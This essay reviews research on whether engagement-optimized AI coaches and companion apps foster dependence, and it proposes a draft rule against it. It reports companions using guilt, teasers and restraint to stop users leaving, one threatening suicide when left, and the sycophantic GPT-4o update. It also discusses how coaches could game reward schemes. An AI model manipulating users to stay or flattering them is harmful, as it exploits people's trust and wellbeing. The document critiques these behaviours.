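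## Whether AI products built for engagement make users dependent

The Dutch fee prolonged treatment through individual therapists, who each still had to decide to see a client again. At an AI company, nobody has to make that decision. The company can test several versions of a coach and keep the one people use most, which may lengthen coaching without any employee intending it. Longer coaching isn't in itself evidence of dependence, though.

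### How the choice of score can favor longer coaching

Suppose a company compares two styles of AI coach for people who keep putting off a difficult request at work, such as asking a manager for fewer night shifts. In the short style, the coach helps the user plan the request in one session, has him write and rehearse it himself in the next, and goes over the result with him in a third, after which he has no reason to return. In the long style, the coach sympathizes with each week's complaints and drafts messages whenever he asks, and he comes back for 20 sessions.

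Users rate each session out of 10. Every long session gets 8. The three short sessions get 8, 5 and 8, with the lower score in the middle because rehearsing is uncomfortable. Three months after the first session, the company also measures how well users are managing at work, on a scale from 0 to 100. All users started at 50. All the numbers are invented.

| Score | Short style | Long style | Style selected |
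|---|---|---|---|
| Total sessions per user | 3 | 20 | Long |
| Average satisfaction per session | 7 | 8 | Long |
| Functioning three months later | 75 | 60 | Short |

If the company goes by total sessions, the long style wins, even if users hate it but keep coming back. If it goes by average satisfaction, either style could win. The short style would have won with an average of 8.7 if users had rated its sessions 9, 8 and 9. Average satisfaction therefore penalizes useful discomfort, but not short help as such. If the company adds up the ratings instead, the long style wins by 160 points to 21 because it has more sessions.

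The short style doesn't always lead to better functioning either. For people with recurrent depression, 20 sessions might lead to a functioning score of 80 and three sessions to a score of 65. In that case, the company should choose the long style.

However, functioning is much harder to measure than engagement. Apps collect session counts and ratings automatically, while measuring functioning takes three months and depends on answers from people who may have deleted the app. A company that would prefer to use functioning as its measure may still use engagement because it already has that data.

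### Choosing designs by retention

Companies usually compare designs with an A/B test, in which they give two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and see which does better. If they judge the versions by retention, they will tend to keep whatever brings people back. That could include reminders, a warmer tone or a question at the end of every reply, all of which a company can add without changing the model itself.

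Most of what is publicly known about OpenAI's approach to engagement comes from a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Khaleej Times' reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, quotes a spokesperson who describes the company's aim as "healthy engagement" and says it pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. According to a summary by The Decoder, daily and weekly return rates became key measures of ChatGPT's success. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* recounts that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about a version in spring 2025, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

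Return rates have the same weakness as subscription renewals, since neither shows whether the product is helping.

Much less is known about the companies behind AI companions. Their prices and advertisements make their incentives clear, but outsiders don't know which tests they run or what they do with the results.

### Training a model on user approval

During training, a model can also learn to please users. A developer has the model write several replies to a message, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If part of the score comes from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model learns to write replies that users approve of when they read them.

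Consider the woman whose coach drafts her messages to her sister. Suppose 80% of users approve when a coach writes such a message for them, and 60% approve when it asks them to try first. Training on those ratings makes the coach draft messages more often. Each rating may be honest, but it covers only one reply. A user's approval of tonight's message doesn't show whether she wants to lose the habit of writing her own.

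The documented case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the model's main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

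OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't stop the update. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the checks. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the model.

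OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 24, and it had reached all users by the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, but it doesn't rule out dependence, because a user can be satisfied for years with a coach that makes all his decisions.

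The case is good evidence that training partly on approval can change a model's behavior in ways its developer didn't want, and that an A/B test can miss the change. It isn't evidence about dependence, because the update was live for only a few days and OpenAI published no measurements of whether anyone relied on the model more as a result. The two routes also overlapped. User ratings helped produce the model's behavior, and users' reactions in A/B tests, which OpenAI says measure usage patterns among other things, then helped get it released.

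*Always Want to Use it for Everything* reports a slight link between sycophancy and dependence. The researchers asked 290 young adults how 15 features of chatbots affected their use. The only feature that clearly separated those who called themselves dependent from the rest was the way a chatbot validates or supports their thoughts and feelings. Dependent participants said this somewhat increased their use, while the others reported roughly no effect. Validation may have led them to depend on chatbots, or people who already relied on a chatbot may have valued its support more.

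### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A user who says goodbye has said she wants to stop, so the app's reply is a good place to look for design that works against her. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first measured how often users say goodbye. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye. On two of the services, more than half of very long conversations did, so the most involved users give an app the most chances to keep them from leaving.

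The researchers then tested six popular apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, although the researchers describe these as real farewells. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. One common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others were to imply that leaving would hurt the companion, or to hint at something interesting the user would miss. Some companions wrote as though they were physically stopping the user from going.

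| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31.2%. De Freitas and colleagues see the contrast as evidence that an app's purpose affects how it responds to departing users. They may be right, but Flourish is only one app. How the other five apps earn money doesn't explain the differences among them very well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulation of the five, while Chai had the lowest.

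The audit also can't show that anyone designed these replies. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A clingy reply may come from a character's description, from the fiction a model was trained on, or from an instruction to keep people talking. A company that judges its characters by how much time users spend with them has little reason to remove such replies, whatever their origin.

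To test whether such replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly assigned each person to a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, all modeled on the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. After the neutral reply, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages. After the companion said it wanted to say "one more thing" before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four replies also kept people longer than the neutral one, by 26 to 47 seconds.

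Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that in about three-quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. For example, one person whose companion had written that it was grabbing their arm offered to come back after eight that evening.

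In another experiment, the researchers showed 1,137 adults a single exchange from a fictional app and asked whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, intent to quit averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 43 after the "one more thing" reply, and 74 after the companion tried to restrain the user by grabbing their arm. A company that tests both engagement and complaints would therefore probably drop the arm-grabbing reply and keep the "one more thing" reply, which held people longest and made them no more inclined to quit than the neutral reply did.

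These experiments show that a few words can keep people in a conversation they meant to leave. But staying an extra minute and a half is not dependence, and nobody followed the participants to see whether they came back the next day or coped less well without the companion.

### Companions that resist being left

Interviews with long-term users show what this pressure can be like over months. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people described romantic relationships they had begun with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats, so the researchers could often check what the AI had written. Some participants used companion apps, and others general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

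Several companions acted as if they needed care. When one man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately tried to find out what was worrying it. Another participant said her companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved it and didn't believe her when she swore she did. Companions also ended message after message with a question, even when the user had reached a natural stopping point.

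Praise could also lead to reliance. One woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgment more often. A good coach might also have comforted her, but would probably have asked what she wanted to try next.

The most alarming case involved a woman whose AI companion insulted her and told her what to wear. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. She left anyway, and is now afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the company may not have intended this behavior, but it still offered her the companion without preventing such a threat.

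Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to keep people using them. Their evidence shows what the systems wrote and how people felt about it, but can't establish what the companies intended. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the study, so these users could leave. However, one of the six nearly kept the app because of what her companion wrote when she said goodbye. The researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, who may have had more dramatic experiences than most.

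Reddit posts provide many more accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analyzed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a classifier judged relevant to teenagers. Some writers described guilt or obligation toward a companion they knew was artificial. The researchers had searched for terms related to attachment and overuse, so these posts, too, show that such experiences occur but not how common they are.

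### What the MIT and OpenAI trial found

Only an experiment that follows people over time can show whether a chatbot's design changes how dependent they become. In the largest so far, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (anything the person liked, a personal topic set each day or a non-personal one).

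The trial measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about needing the chatbot and feeling distress when separated from it. It also measured loneliness, time spent with other people, and problematic use. The table separates results based on random assignment from those that aren't.

| Comparison | Result | Does it rest on random assignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and text, minutes of daily use | Neutral voice 5.6, engaging voice 6.2, text 4.4 | Yes |
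| Voice and text, after adjusting for time spent | Slightly less dependence and loneliness with either voice | Partly |
| Personal and open-ended topics, after adjusting for time spent | Slightly less dependence but slightly more loneliness with personal topics | Partly |
| Heavier and lighter daily use | More dependence and loneliness, and less time with people, among heavier users | No |
| All participants, before and after | Slightly less loneliness, and slightly less time with people | No |

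The researchers assigned the voices at random but then adjusted for how long people chatted, which the voices had affected. If the engaging voice leads people to chat for longer, and chatting for longer makes them more dependent, adjusting for time removes that part of the voice's effect. The adjusted results compare people who chatted for equally long, so the full effect of the engaging voice could be less favorable.

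Still, people in the trial spent about 40% longer with the engaging voice than with text, but reported less dependence when time spent was equal. The trial therefore doesn't support the simple claim that engaging design makes people dependent. Text conversations contained more emotional content and personal disclosure, which may partly explain why text users reported more dependence. All these differences were small.

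Heavy users ended the trial lonelier and more dependent than light users, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But the researchers didn't assign people to chat for longer, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier, loneliness made them chat more, or both. For example, someone going through a breakup during those four weeks might feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more as a result.

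The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. The small average fall in loneliness could therefore be due to the season or to taking part in a study, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people dependent at all, only whether some versions do so more than others.

### Results that showed no clear effect

In the trial, people who used the engaging voice didn't spend significantly more or less time with others than people who used text. The differences between personal and open-ended conversations were smaller among people who chatted for longer.

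Such results are only mildly reassuring, because most participants used the chatbot very little. Use averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Dependence started low, at 1.45 out of 5, but the researchers first measured it after a week of use, so they would have missed any effect that appeared in the first few days. The trial also covered a month of short chats with ChatGPT, so it reveals little about people who spend three hours a night with a companion app that pleads with them to stay.

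### Following people for longer

Studies that follow companion users over time come closer to that situation, but they lack random assignment. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already had an AI companion chatted once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot the researchers had built. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge.

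This suggests that attachment comes partly from users themselves, and that they can become attached to a system with few special features. If so, removing manipulative replies would not prevent all attachment. But the study measured how people saw the chatbot and did not test whether they coped less well without it.

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* summarizes another longitudinal study, by Chandra and colleagues, in which long-term use made people feel more attached to chatbots while their relationships with other people stayed largely intact. Growing attachment is weak evidence of harm by itself, as it was for the clients Geurtzen and colleagues followed in group therapy.

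To find out whether design for engagement causes dependence, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a coach tuned to retain them or one tuned to help them function well later, and let them use it as much as they liked. After several months, the researchers would take the coaches away for a few weeks and see how well people handled an unfamiliar problem. AI companies already do the first half of this experiment when they A/B test a new version. They would have to add the follow-up and publish the results even if users of the more profitable version did worse.

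### Looking for overreliance in conversations

Dependence is also hard to study because researchers don't agree on how to recognize it. Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs in what people write to their AI companions. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviors that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI judge whether a feeling is justified, and 35 harms, ranging from distress to damaged relationships with other people. A harm counted only if the conversation linked it to the AI. For example, one man told his companion about his wife's affair, and it responded by asking his name. His distress at that response counted as a harm, but his grief over the affair did not count by itself.

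Three to five people coded each conversation, and the researchers kept the labels a majority agreed on. After excluding conversations that were only fictional role-play, they had 114 conversations from 110 adults. They found at least one overreliance behavior in 72 of these (63.2%) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%).

The 63.2% is easy to misread, because some of the behaviors are very mild. The table shows how common eight of them were.

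| Behavior | Conversations (of 114) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 51% |
| Sharing details of private life | 35 | 31% |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 19% |
| Turning to the AI for comfort or emotional support | 16 | 14% |
| Letting it judge emotional matters | 13 | 11% |
| Claiming that only the AI can meet a need | 5 | 4% |
| Seeing no need to talk to other people | 5 | 4% |
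| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1% |

The most common behavior is what companion apps are sold for. One conversation counted because the user asked a companion to talk about its "life as a spy". The behaviors closest to dependence in the strict sense, such as not needing other people, were rare. Nguyen and colleagues treat all 14 behaviors as possible warning signs and say that none proves harm. Their result does not show that 63% of companion users are overreliant.

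The behaviors were also more concentrated than the average suggests. Only 9.8% of users' messages contained one, and five conversations accounted for 61% of those messages. A few people relied on their companions intensely, while most showed only occasional signs of reliance.

The figure for harm has a different weakness, because the list of harms includes dependency and attachment. Some of the overlap between overreliance and harm therefore follows from the definitions. The harm is clearer in other cases, though its cause may not be. One woman wrote that it made her sad to be venting to an AI because she felt she had no one else, but the companion may have made her loneliness more visible without causing it.

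The sample was highly selected. The conversations came from an earlier survey of 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, 167 of whom agreed to donate their chats. Some of the chats were unusable. People with the most painful or embarrassing histories may have refused, or people with strong feelings about their companions may have been more willing to take part. Hwang and colleagues also started from a survey of 303 companion users, so the two studies probably share participants and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

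Many of the chat histories were also too short to show dependence, which develops over time. Among the 63 donors whose records had usable dates, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find the 14 behaviors automatically. The models detected 12 satisfactorily but never detected the user who returned compulsively or those who saw no need to talk to others, though there were too few examples of either behavior to test properly. The researchers also made the task easier by including the behavior being tested in one in five test messages. By comparison, users let the AI judge emotional matters in only about 0.7% of messages in the full set of conversations.

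That difference affects how many of a detector's alarms are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. In a test of 1,000 messages with 200 true cases, it raises 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones. In 1,000 ordinary messages with seven true cases, it raises about six correct alarms and 50 false ones. A company that acted on every alarm in ordinary use would mostly be questioning people who had done nothing unusual.

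### Frequency, growth and session length

Simple usage data avoid some of these problems, though some measures of time are more informative than others. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 74 of the 290 participants agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots. This group typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, and their use had "increased a lot" over time, while the others' had increased a little. Session length and how long ago participants had started using chatbots did not clearly distinguish the two groups.

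This is another reason to doubt the three-hour reminders that some laws require. But frequency is also a flawed measure. Participants regarded constant use as part of what dependence means, so those who used chatbots most often were bound to be more likely to call themselves dependent. The finding shows what young adults mean by the word, but it is weaker evidence that frequent use makes them less capable.

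Existing questionnaires did even worse at identifying dependence. People who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with statements from published scales, such as that they could not bear to lose access to chatbots. Many of those scales borrow from research on addiction or emotional dependence, but these participants mainly had other worries. A programmer noticed their coding skills fading after they switched from writing code to reviewing the AI's. Another participant felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Both could score low on a scale that measures distress and longing.

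Growth in use is probably the more useful warning sign because it compares a person with her own past, but it can have innocent explanations, such as a new job or a newborn baby. It can also miss dependence. The woman whose coach drafts her messages could have used it for half an hour every evening all year while writing fewer of the messages to her sister herself. A company would see that change only if it looked at what she uses the coach for.

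## How a rule against fostering dependence could be written for AI coaches

A rule against fostering dependence would give companies a reason to find out what people use an AI coach for and whether it still helps them. No company or professional body has adopted the draft rule proposed here. It applies when a company sells a product as a coach, or when a user asks a general chatbot for help with a personal goal over several sessions. The company must make sure the coach and the rest of the app follow it.

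1. Before coaching starts, the user and the coach write down what the user wants to be able to do without the coach. They set a review date at most six weeks ahead, and a new date at each review.
2. The company may encourage a user to continue only while it is reasonably clear that the user is benefiting. If a review leaves this unclear, the coach tells the user, the app stops prompting the user to return, and the coach suggests a different method, a break or other help.
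3. The coach teaches the user to do the work, and does less of it as the user improves.
4. Neither the coach nor the app makes it harder to end a conversation, take a break or cancel.
5. Before coaching ends or changes substantially, the company gives notice, and the coach helps the user plan for setbacks and find other help. The user may return at any time.
6. A user need not work toward finishing if continued coaching is holding a gain or preventing a relapse. The same applies if the user has considered the facts at a calm moment and prefers to keep relying on the coach. The user and the coach review either arrangement at least twice a year.

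### The professional duties behind each clause

Clause 1 adapts CAMFT's duty to develop and review treatment plans with clients and EMCC Global's duty to keep coaching to a length that suits its goals. The goal has to describe something the user will do alone. For example, a man whose goal is to phone his brother himself after a quarrel can tell after six weeks whether he has done it. "Feel supported" would be a poor goal because any pleasant conversation would meet it. The user can change the goal, but the app keeps the old one visible with its date, much as CAMFT members document major changes to a treatment plan.

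Clause 2 takes its wording from CAMFT's Standard 3.8 but requires less. When the benefit is unclear, a CAMFT member has to end therapy, while the AI company only has to stop encouraging the user and explain why.

Clause 3 combines EMCC Global's duty to promote independence with fading, the gradual withdrawal of help. Kelly and colleagues call the AI equivalent of fading "scaffold then fade". The coach might write an opening line for a user who dreads parties in week 1, comment on a line she wrote herself in week 4, and only hear how the party went in week 8. Kelly and colleagues want users to agree to this before they start and to control the pace. Their evidence for letting users set the pace is indirect because it comes from a meta-analysis of personalized digital programs in general.

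Clause 4 requires an AI coach to respect the right to leave that CAMFT and EMCC Global give clients, and to follow CAMFT's ban on undue influence. The clause rules out pleas, teasers and guilt when a user says goodbye. It also covers cancellation pages and unrequested messages. A coach may still reply to a goodbye that follows talk of suicide. The app may also send reminders the user has asked for, because many people give up on an app before it could help them.

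Clause 5 adapts pre-termination counseling and the duty not to abandon a client. EMCC Global also requires coaches to carry out any follow-up they have agreed to, so the AI coach should check in once, about three months after the last session, if the user wants that. Namvarpour and colleagues point out that people who leave may want to keep their conversation history or erase what they disclosed, so the app should offer both options. The clause should also include plans for a shutdown.

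Clause 6 makes exceptions for the AI equivalent of maintenance treatment and for reliance that the user endorses on reflection. Without the second, the coach would have to keep giving writing lessons to someone who only wants her emails written. Both exceptions need review dates, since without them a company could put every long-term user under one exception or the other.

### Who has to show that coaching helps

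Clause 2 uses the stricter of the two burdens of proof in therapy, which requires the helper to show that the help is working. This burden is appropriate for an AI company, which knows much more than the user about whether coaching works and would otherwise benefit most from never measuring it.

The case for ending the coaching whenever the company can't show a benefit is much weaker. Suppose a review leaves the benefit unclear for 100 users, 40 of whom are benefiting. A duty to end coaching would take useful help from those 40, some of whom have no other help. If coaching continued without any disclosure, the other 60 would keep paying for coaching that doesn't help them, assuming that it does. Under clause 2, all 100 hear what the evidence shows and decide for themselves whether to continue. Some will decide badly, but the company can no longer profit from their ignorance of the evidence.

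### What does not transfer from therapy

A licensing board can stop a therapist from practicing, but AI coaches are not licensed. The duty therefore has to fall on the company that offers the coach, and someone outside the company has to check that it complies.

An AI coach may also never receive information about how things turned out for the user. A therapist can see that a client looks exhausted, and may hear from the client's doctor, but the coach has little beyond what the user types. A user who stops typing may have recovered, given up or switched to another chatbot, so the rule needs to require follow-up after the last session.

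A client who has one hour of therapy a week spends the other 167 hours without the therapist and has to cope alone. An AI coach is available during all of them, so the user doesn't practice coping without help unless the coach plans it, for instance by suggesting that she make two phone calls before they next talk. Turning a user away also does little good, since other chatbots are always available and she can open one within a minute.

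People also use the same system for ordinary tasks, such as correcting a typo, and don't want to be asked what they learned from them. The rule therefore covers only work toward a personal goal, though it isn't always clear what counts. The woman whose coach drafts messages to her sister may see this as help with typing or as part of her difficulty with her family. The coach can't tell which from her request, so it should ask her at a review and act on her answer.

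### Four ways to measure dependence

The most direct measure of self-sufficiency is how well the user performs without the coach. The user handles an unfamiliar situation without the coach before coaching starts, at each review and three months after coaching ends. Someone who doesn't know which stage the user has reached rates the result. A user with social anxiety, for example, might phone a shop to return a faulty kettle. It is difficult to find tasks that are new each time but equally hard, and users may get help from another chatbot. The company also learns little from testing someone who never wanted the skill.

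A company can also ask randomly chosen volunteers to pause for a week or two and compare them with users who carry on. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users, who mostly used it for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites. Loneliness fell about 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also saw others in person more often. Two weeks after the pause, that group was still less lonely than the one-day group (by 0.16 standard deviations) and felt more competent and autonomous. Their emotional state and general well-being showed no clear change.

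The effect on loneliness did not depend on how many minutes a day people had spent with AI, but it was larger for people with older accounts. This is another reason not to treat heavy daily use as a measure of harm.

This method's great strength is random assignment, and a trial isn't very expensive. Zhao and colleagues paid people $80 for completing the two weeks, so a two-week pause for 300 users would cost about $24,000 plus the surveys. But they accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out some of the most dependent. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. Of those who stayed in the two-week group, 19% broke the pause. The trial measured how people felt and whom they saw, so a test for dependence would have to add an unaided task during the pause. A company shouldn't ask someone in crisis to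 take part, so the results won't cover the users it should worry about most.

A company could ask users three questions a month about their ties to other people, such as whom they would call for help. Mood scores can miss a problem here, because a user may feel calmer while her friendships lapse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship with the chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. However, only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use a companion, so the link may not be causal. Friendships also change for other reasons, such as moving or having children. The answers are private, so the company should collect them only from users who agree.

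Finally, a company can look at why users return. It first has to separate the visits users start from those the app starts. In *RealCompanion* (2026), a study of ten people's conversations, the companion started the conversation on 217 of 430 days of use. A retention figure that counted all those days would partly measure the app's own messages. When a user starts the conversation, the coach can occasionally ask whether she came to practice something, to get a task done or because she didn't want to be alone.

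The answers matter because different reasons call for different responses. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes people who were trying to cut down their chatbot use. All four who had used a chatbot as a companion said that building real relationships helped, but all three who had used it for escapist role-play said it didn't. Reports from seven people are only suggestive, and users may not know or admit why they return.

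A low return rate doesn't show much by itself either. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 22% of people assigned to a chatbot used it again in the four weeks after the study, compared with 62% of those assigned to word games. The higher rate for word games doesn't show that they made people less able to cope.

All four measurements have further drawbacks. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of ways to study people's use of AI over time, warns that people behave differently when they know someone is logging their conversations, and that controlled studies typically last only weeks.

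### What current benchmarks show

Several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models, now score whether a model's replies encourage reliance. A company can run them before it releases a coach.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviors, with 500 simulated messages for each. Another model graded the replies, starting from ten points and deducting for each fault. In the learning test, the user asks for guidance on a problem and says not to give the answer away. A reply that gives the complete answer loses seven points. The average score on this test was only 33.5%. That is a poor result even if AI should always defer to users, because these users had asked not to be given the answer.

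In the test of social boundaries, a user proposes that the model become her boyfriend or financial adviser, for example. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5%, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%, so newer models don't necessarily do better. Low scores may partly reflect the grading, since a model loses points if it doesn't mention the dangers of emotional dependence. Daily users might reasonably find that warning tiresome if it were repeated in every conversation.

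*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts based on Reddit posts about AI companionship. It sorts replies by whether they reinforce companionship or maintain boundaries, and draws partly on DarkBench, an earlier benchmark for manipulative behavior. In one prompt, a user felt that only the AI truly understood her. Claude encouraged her to nurture her relationships with people, while Gemma asked what else was on her mind and told her it was there. All four models tested reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries.

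*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and broadest results. It adapts 26 sets of criteria, including some from HumanAgencyBench, and tests ten models in simulated conversations of up to six turns.

| Benchmark | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HumanAgencyBench, 25 models | Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% on average |
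| HumanAgencyBench, 25 models | Helping a user learn without giving the answer | 33.5% on average, 62.0% for the best model |
| INTIMA, 4 models | Reinforcing companionship or maintaining boundaries | Reinforcing was more common in all four |
| ImpactBench, 10 models | Avoiding behaviors that promote emotional dependence | 35.0% on average, 59.7% for the best model |
| ImpactBench, 10 models | Avoiding doing the user's thinking | 22.9% on average |

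Another result bears directly on clause 4. Models invited the user to continue or come back in all but 1.7% of the relevant ImpactBench conversations. A rate that high suggests that the test may also count ordinary politeness, such as an offer to help again. Still, if a coach ends nearly every conversation with an invitation, users will find it harder to stop.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also describe a case in which a model stopped teaching under pressure. A simulated student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but it wrote the entire essay when the student pushed. The simulated users were designed to be persistent, and reviewers judged that most of them applied significant or extreme pressure, so the study's scores probably overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. The majority verdict of outside experts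 matched the automated judge's verdict in 83.3% of the conversations they checked.

Short tests may also miss problems that build up slowly. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated long relationships between AI companions and young users. Its risk estimates became stable only after 140 turns, and shorter tests underestimated the risk. Adults using a coach may differ, but six turns are clearly too few to show whether a coach gradually reduces its help.

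A model can also be charming without being useful. *CompanionBench* (2026), which distinguishes real support from displays of warmth, ranked models built for role-play near the bottom, although they were the most immersive.

These benchmarks are an easy way to check for conduct that clauses 3 and 4 prohibit, but none of them measures whether a person becomes dependent or whether the coaching helps anyone. A coach can also lose points for following clause 6, because the judge is given only one conversation, which may not show that the user decided months ago to let the coach write her emails. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to maximize their scores.

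### Rewarding independence in training

If a developer scores each session separately and ignores whether the user comes back, the coach isn't rewarded for encouraging return visits, which removes the most obvious incentive to foster dependence. That incentive can return by accident if the developer samples training sessions from ordinary records. Among 100 users, ten who talk to the coach daily produce 280 sessions in four weeks, and 90 who talk to it weekly produce 360. The ten daily users then supply 44% of the training data, and each influences the model seven times as much as a weekly user. Sampling the same number of sessions from each user avoids this.

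Session scores also can't reward independence that appears months later. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest's mixed signals mean anything. Answering "They're probably just busy" is kind once, but repeating it for weeks keeps the user from facing the situation, and no single-session score penalizes it.

The developer could add a reward for how well users manage three months later, but it would have to be large. Suppose drafting a user's message earns a session score of 0.8, while helping him write it himself earns 0.6 and raises his chance of later independence by 2 percentage points. The later reward would have to exceed 10 points to make helping him write the better choice, because 2% of 10 is 0.2, the difference between the two session scores. There would also be only one outcome for perhaps 24 sessions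 of 15 replies each, making it hard to tell which of those 360 replies made the difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Anderson and colleagues describe three ways to get a longer-term signal. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to later well-being, such as helping a user tolerate uncertainty, though researchers would first have to confirm the link. A developer could also train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. The third option, which takes the most resources, is to compare whole conversation histories and prefer those that ended with less regret.

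Any of these methods can be gamed, as can simpler rules and audits.

| Method | What it does well | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied within each session | Catches pleas to stay and work done for the user, immediately and cheaply | Withhold answers, or add a stock line about talking to friends |
| Rewards for delayed outcomes | Can reward independence that appears months later | Send struggling users away early, or set easy goals |
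| Outside audit | Can also cover notifications, discounts and users who left | Prepare for known tests, or give auditors a better version |

Session rules risk encouraging coaches to withhold answers. A coach scored on making users think may respond to every request with "What do you think?", even when a user has ten minutes to apologize to his boss. A fairer score would allow immediate help with urgent requests and measure whether the user can do more of the next similar task himself.

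A company that measures delayed outcomes should count everyone who started coaching, because it could otherwise raise its success rate by leaving people out. Suppose 100 people start and 60 of them would do well. If the coach dismisses 30 of the other 40 in week 3 as unsuited to coaching, and the company follows up only the remaining 70, its success rate rises from 60% to 86% although nobody has done any better.

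A delayed reward also creates an incentive for the model to influence a user over months. Scoring each session separately avoided this incentive. The model might learn to talk the user into a smaller goal, or to make him ashamed of needing help so that he reports needing less.

For now, it seems best to train the coach with session rules and use delayed outcomes to choose between finished versions. With 2,000 users on each version, one outcome per user is enough to detect a difference of five percentage points, even if nobody knows which replies caused it. Anderson and colleagues likewise suggest using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Auditors would then check whether the company picked the version that left users better able to manage alone.

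### Three users over 12 weeks

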